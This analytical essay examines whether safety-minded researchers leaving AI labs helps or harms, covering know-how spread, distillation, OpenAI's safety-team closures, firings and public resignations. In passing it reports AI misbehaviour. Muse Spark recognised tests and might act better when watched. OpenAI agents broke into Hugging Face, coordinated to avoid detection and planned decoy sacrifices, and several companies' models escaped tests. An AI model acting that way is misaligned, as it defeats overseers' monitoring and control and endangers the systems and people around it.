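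In the table, however, Moonshot AI, a much smaller company in Beijing, scored two points higher than Muse Wonder without any known campaign to hire the leaders' staff. Meta's approach was therefore not the only way to catch up, and perhaps not an efficient one. As with the Korean and Taiwanese chip firms, the engineers Meta hired helped a company that already had money, equipment and a research staff, and nobody knows how far Meta would have got without them.

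Meta's precautions improved over the same period. Recruits from more careful companies may have brought some of their old employers' habits with them. Meta moved up the AI Safety Index, though its overall grade was still only D+, and it tested Muse Spark for dangerous abilities under an updated safety framework. It also published a finding by the evaluation company Apollo Research that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Models that do this may behave better in tests than in use, but Meta decided that the finding was no reason to delay the release.

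### What rivals learn without hiring anyone

Moonshot's score shows that know-how reaches competitors in many ways. The oldest is publication. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for others to build something similar. Companies have since become more secretive, which makes what their staff know more valuable to rivals. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, training data and training compute, and cited competition as one reason.

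Know-how also spreads through open-weight models. Meta has kept its best Muse models closed, but Wang told Fried that the company had recently released the weights of another, Muse Glimmer. Some of what Meta learned from its recruits may therefore reach companies that have never hired from a leading developer. Companies near the bottom of the Safety Index can learn more from open models than leading developers can, because these models trail the best closed ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its new index, the best open-weight models scored 32, which was 26 points below the top model.

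A company can also learn from a closed model's answers through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If that is accurate, those companies learned far more from Claude's answers than they could have from any one departing researcher. Distillation is limited, though, because a company can see from the answers what a model can do but not how its developer trained it.

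Other companies also make the same discoveries independently, especially once they know something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. As Arrow would have expected, other developers could learn from OpenAI's product which direction to try.

Together, these channels keep the followers fairly close. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may have widened since. The best open-weight developer's top model was three points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the new version. But that change came from the new version's harder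 tests, so the older tests may have been too easy to show a gap that already existed.

If a rival will learn nearly everything within seven months anyway, even a researcher who could pass on all of a leading developer's know-how would save that rival at most seven months. The true figure is probably far lower, because much of a leader's advantage is not know-how. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens et al., 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that, at the frontier, greater training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. If secret methods accounted for the other 10 to 20 percent of a seven-month lead, all of the company's secrets together would be worth three to six weeks.

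A share of performance does not convert exactly into a share of time, so those estimates in weeks are only rough. They still suggest that one recruit moving between two frontier developers would very rarely save the new employer 120 days, the largest value considered for g.

Mertens and colleagues found that a company's own techniques mattered much more away from the frontier, and that a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold. Meta's tenfold improvement on Llama 4 fits that pattern. Many of the least careful developers are some way behind the leaders, so they have the most to gain from a recruit who knows how to train models efficiently, if they have the chips to use that knowledge.

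### When AI does more of the research

All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most AI research. As AI systems take over more of it, a rival without the right expert could find the answer itself by running thousands of automated experiments. If this made research five times as fast, a warning about a dead end that used to take 120 days would save only 24.

But if the whole field moved five times as fast, a 24-day head start would represent as much progress as 120 days did before, and the leaver's warning would matter as much as ever. Automated researchers would also still need chips for their experiments, and a failed training run uses just as many whether a person or an AI designed it. Knowing what not to try could therefore remain valuable even when skilled labor is no longer scarce.

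It is hard to check which effect is stronger. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, argued that the share of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure because companies with AI choose different work, such as writing far more code than they would ever have paid people to write. A developer whose AI does most tasks may still depend on a few people to decide which tasks are worth doing, which would explain why companies still value research leaders so highly.

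Automation should also make some know-how harder to take to a new employer. Researchers who direct large teams of AI agents lose access to those agents, and to the unreleased model behind them, the day they resign. But people have to write down much of what they know before an AI agent can use it. Know-how that was once only in a few people's heads becomes text, which a thief or a careless employee can copy without anyone changing jobs.

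## What happens at the developer they leave and in public

A resignation can affect AI development even if the person's know-how never reaches a rival. The staff who stay may be less worried about safety on average, as Hirschman's theory implies, and their employer may become less careful. But someone who resigns can warn the public, and public pressure might slow every developer.

### The dispute over replacement staff

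In August 2026, commenters on forum posts by Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who had called for a coordinated slowdown, argued about which of these effects is larger. One commenter thought worried staff should stay, because people influence the culture where they work and a resignation changes little except to make the company less aware of risk. The commenter expected the average replacement to be "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware", and said that if only some of the worried people quit, progress would slow by 1 percent and the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10 percent.

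Both percentages are guesses, but Gan's model of the race gives a rough idea of what they would mean. The most dangerous period in that model lasts about 18 months, so slowing it by 1 percent adds five and a half days. With Gan's illustrative inputs, that does about as much good as four extra days of safety knowledge. Quitting would do more harm than good if the drop in awareness reduced the field's safety work by more than four days over those 18 months, which seems quite possible.

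The participant who argued for staying also guessed at a much larger effect on speed. If large numbers of people had quit earlier, the participant wrote, that summer's incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests would have happened about a year later. The participant still thought the delay would not have been worth it, because companies without worried staff would disclose less, cover up more and stop asking for regulation.

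Another participant replied that this was the wrong comparison, because people who quit can put the same effort into speaking or organizing against the company. The participant said that whether this achieves more depends on how "far gone" the company is, and thought that Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying.

The two also disagreed about whether safety work inside a company makes anyone safer. They discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers promoted it partly as a safety method, but it also made chatbots far more useful and so sped up the race. The participant who favored staying expected future alignment methods to advance both safety and capabilities too, and concluded that anyone who avoids all capabilities work will contribute little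 to safety. The other accepted that the two are connected but would rather slow both, to give society time to prepare. A third participant, who works at OpenAI, had compromised by pledging not to improve RLHF directly, and had passed up many chances to do so.

If replacements are nearly as able as the people who leave, the vacancy effect is small. The main harm would then be that the developer they leave becomes less careful, which the formula leaves out. How much less careful it becomes must depend on the job. Applicants for a safety job have usually chosen to study the dangers of AI, so a replacement may worry as much as the person who left. Someone hired to take over pretraining work like Jacob Coxon's is more likely to fit the participant's gloomy description.

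### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

More safety staff have publicly left OpenAI than any other developer, so it is the best place to look for these effects. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported that, by Kokotajlo's count, the company's long-term safety staff had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16 by August 2024. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He could not speak for everyone's reasons but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it.

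OpenAI has also closed four teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission.

| Team | Purpose | Closed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on preparation for AGI | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Early 2026 | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
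| Preparedness | Monitoring catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Other groups took over its duties |

The technology site TNW presents the first three closures as a pattern and calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, the team OpenAI had once promised 20 percent of its computing power. The comparison is a little unfair. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Mission Alignment had only seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, and that its purpose was to promote the company's mission. The fourth closure appears in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report.

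Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, an executive responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Safety staff could then work more closely with the people who train the models, but they could also be easier to overrule, since Glaese has to deliver research results too.

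OpenAI also kept hiring for safety, but its safety leaders rarely stayed in the role for long. In 2024 it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness. A former senior employee said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". By the end of 2025 OpenAI was advertising the job again, at a salary of more than $500,000 (Fortune, 2025).

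The company filled the post in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher from Anthropic, who wrote on taking the job that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. This replacement, at least, was aware of the risks. But OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team six months later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four more departures that summer: the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of safety teams, and Achiam.

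Some of the outside evidence from 2026 is unfavorable to OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Redwood Research also took part. According to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the agents set up their own message board, coordinated to avoid detection and planned to "sacrifice" some of their number as decoys. The letter also cites reporting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

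In a separate letter, Representative Casar's office criticized OpenAI for not releasing its logs and said that the company's answers revealed "significant security errors", including poor isolation of the test environment. Both letters are from politicians pressing the company for answers, so their wording is harsher than an auditor's might be. But OpenAI itself admitted one of the weaknesses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says that the company's monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other work in which models used tools.

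The same post is the best evidence against the prediction that a company would cover up problems once its worried staff had left. OpenAI announced in it that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had also begun to monitor far more of its models' activity, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Earlier in August it had slowed the release of its Astra model, perhaps the first time a frontier developer had held back one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A week after the post, Anthropic, which had lost far fewer people, said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks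 first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

OpenAI may have slowed down for business reasons. Albergotti's *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) argued that the company would not last long if its products were unreliable, so fixing its rogue agents was simply part of making a product. If he is right, a company can lose many of its most worried staff and still take precautions against failures that customers would notice. It would have less reason to guard against dangers that don't hurt its business until it is too late to prevent them.

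### Why the resignations may not have caused the changes

The order of events suggests that careful people left OpenAI in large part because the company was already becoming less careful. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his worries about OpenAI's culture began before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three board members focused on AGI safety had "sealed the deal". In his account, people who cared about safety left because they were losing influence. A growing focus on products could have caused both the resignations and the closures.

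The two later closures also fit poorly with the idea. Achiam did not leave OpenAI until months after it disbanded Mission Alignment. No known safety-motivated resignation came just before the Preparedness team closed.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it kept most of its safety staff. It dropped its pledge to pause in the same month that OpenAI's Mission Alignment team closed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems that summer. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but if both weakened their commitments and had such incidents, competition and more capable models explain this at least as well as the resignations from OpenAI do.

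The resignations probably made some of OpenAI's decisions easier. A company meets less resistance when it dissolves a team whose leaders have left, and OpenAI dissolved two such teams in 2024. But nobody knows whether the 14 people who left would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had stayed. Some of them might have spent those two years on teams whose advice the company ignored.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

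The case for staying depends on worried staff being able to press their concerns from inside. In the August debate, someone asked whether Anthropic had ever fired an employee for speaking out against it, and nobody gave an example. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They did not resign, but their case is relevant to how far staff can go in pressing concerns from inside.

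ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports very different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insisted that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had hired to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.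 In the letter, they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The earlier allegation that OpenAI had limited METR's audit, also unproven, makes the researchers' account somewhat more believable. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings may discourage others from speaking up. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly. A safety researcher who is unsure what the company allows them to share will probably tell an outside evaluator less.

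Expressing an opinion seems much safer than sharing information. Gao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both warned publicly about the pace of development while working there. People who left OpenAI in 2024 also complained largely about limits on sharing information. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and Brundage cited limits on publishing when he resigned.

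This weakens the case for staying, since inside information is an employee's main advantage over an outside critic. But quitting doesn't solve the problem either, because people who leave usually still have a duty to keep trade secrets and no longer get new inside information.

Some people on the forum had suggested that worried researchers go on strike instead of resigning. They expected a strike to attract so much press attention that the employer would not risk firing anyone, while others thought the strikers would just lose their jobs. The October firings suggest that OpenAI, at least, will accept bad publicity to remove people it no longer trusts.

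### What people have achieved from outside

Kokotajlo's departure supports the case for leaving, because one of its effects is easy to trace. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from them. His refusal made it safer for former employees to criticize the company, which he could not have achieved by staying.

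His attempts to influence the law went less well. In August 2024 he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. They said that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith", Goldman reported. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than Kokotajlo's. He announced it on X on September 8, 2026, and the post had more than 115 million views by the next day, Curi reported. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). View counts include repeated and accidental views, but those can't explain the nineteenfold difference between Coxon's post and Leike's.

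Coxon's argument was similar to Leike's and Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was better, because many Americans had turned against the AI industry over its data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent said it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. He also suggests that the post may have benefited from an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable the more often they see it. Cascades can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and they can start almost by accident, so the next person who resigns cannot count on a similar audience.

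People who had stayed at Anthropic made the post harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported.

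Neither opinion was new among specialists. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI and suffer extinction or a similar disaster as a result. But readers who might have taken Coxon for a disgruntled former employee now heard the same thing from senior people who still worked there. If all of them had resigned earlier, nobody inside could have confirmed what he said. The response to his post therefore supports both sides of the forum debate, since his resignation drew attention and support from colleagues who had stayed gave him credibility.

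Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also mentions Senator Bernie Sanders' plan for a law to pause AI development, though he seems to have been working on it already. The US government did not change its position. On the day of Coxon's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios.

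### What had begun before Coxon's post

Four days after the post, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Most of these leaders had been saying similar things for months, so their statements that week don't show that one researcher changed their minds.

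| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hassabis and Amodei say at Davos that a slower pace would probably be better |
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a coordinated slowdown or pause |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models escaped from tests |
| July 28 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei also signs |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it is slowing the release of Astra |
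| August 18 | OpenAI reports its two-week training pause |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a model much more powerful than Astra |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6 | Pachocki warns against racing forward at all costs |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree |

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* covered the remarks at Davos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that the June proposal came from two senior Anthropic employees, who warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. Altman's tone also changed before Coxon's post. Axios reported that he said in July that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt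 "viscerally", and that companies might have to pace development while society adapted.

Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", which points to the summer's incidents rather than to a resignation four days earlier. Executives seldom credit a departing critic, though, and Anthropic had good reason to respond. One of its researchers had just told a huge audience that it was gambling with people's lives, and a day later the company still had not commented, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon's post may well have affected when the essay came out and how many people read it, but it is much less likely to have changed what Amodei thought.

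A developer also gives up little by agreeing to a slowdown as long as everyone else has to agree first. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits in several states. Pachocki's own warning was less one-sided than the headlines suggested. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki also argued that the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, and called this the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

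### Whether any developer slowed down because of it

No developer is publicly known to have changed its training schedule because of Coxon's post. OpenAI's pauses all came before it, and the company attributed them to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's hacking ability. The pauses were also limited. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it would slow down, and had started training the more powerful model ten days after its post about pacing.

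Anthropic's decision to delay its next large pretraining run, which Shaya Zarkesh described in November, is the later change that the post is most likely to have influenced. Amodei had by then publicly committed to a slower pace, so the post may have contributed indirectly. But the escapes from tests gave Anthropic a separate reason to delay, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

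Even a small chance of slowing a developer would matter, because the formula's estimate of the harm from know-how is also small. Suppose a public resignation has a 5 percent chance of causing a less careful developer to pause for two weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer. The expected delay is 0.7 days, slightly more than the 0.67 days that less careful rivals gain from the average leaver's know-how. The 5 percent figure is invented and probably too high for most resignations. For example, no developer is known to have paused because Sharma left.
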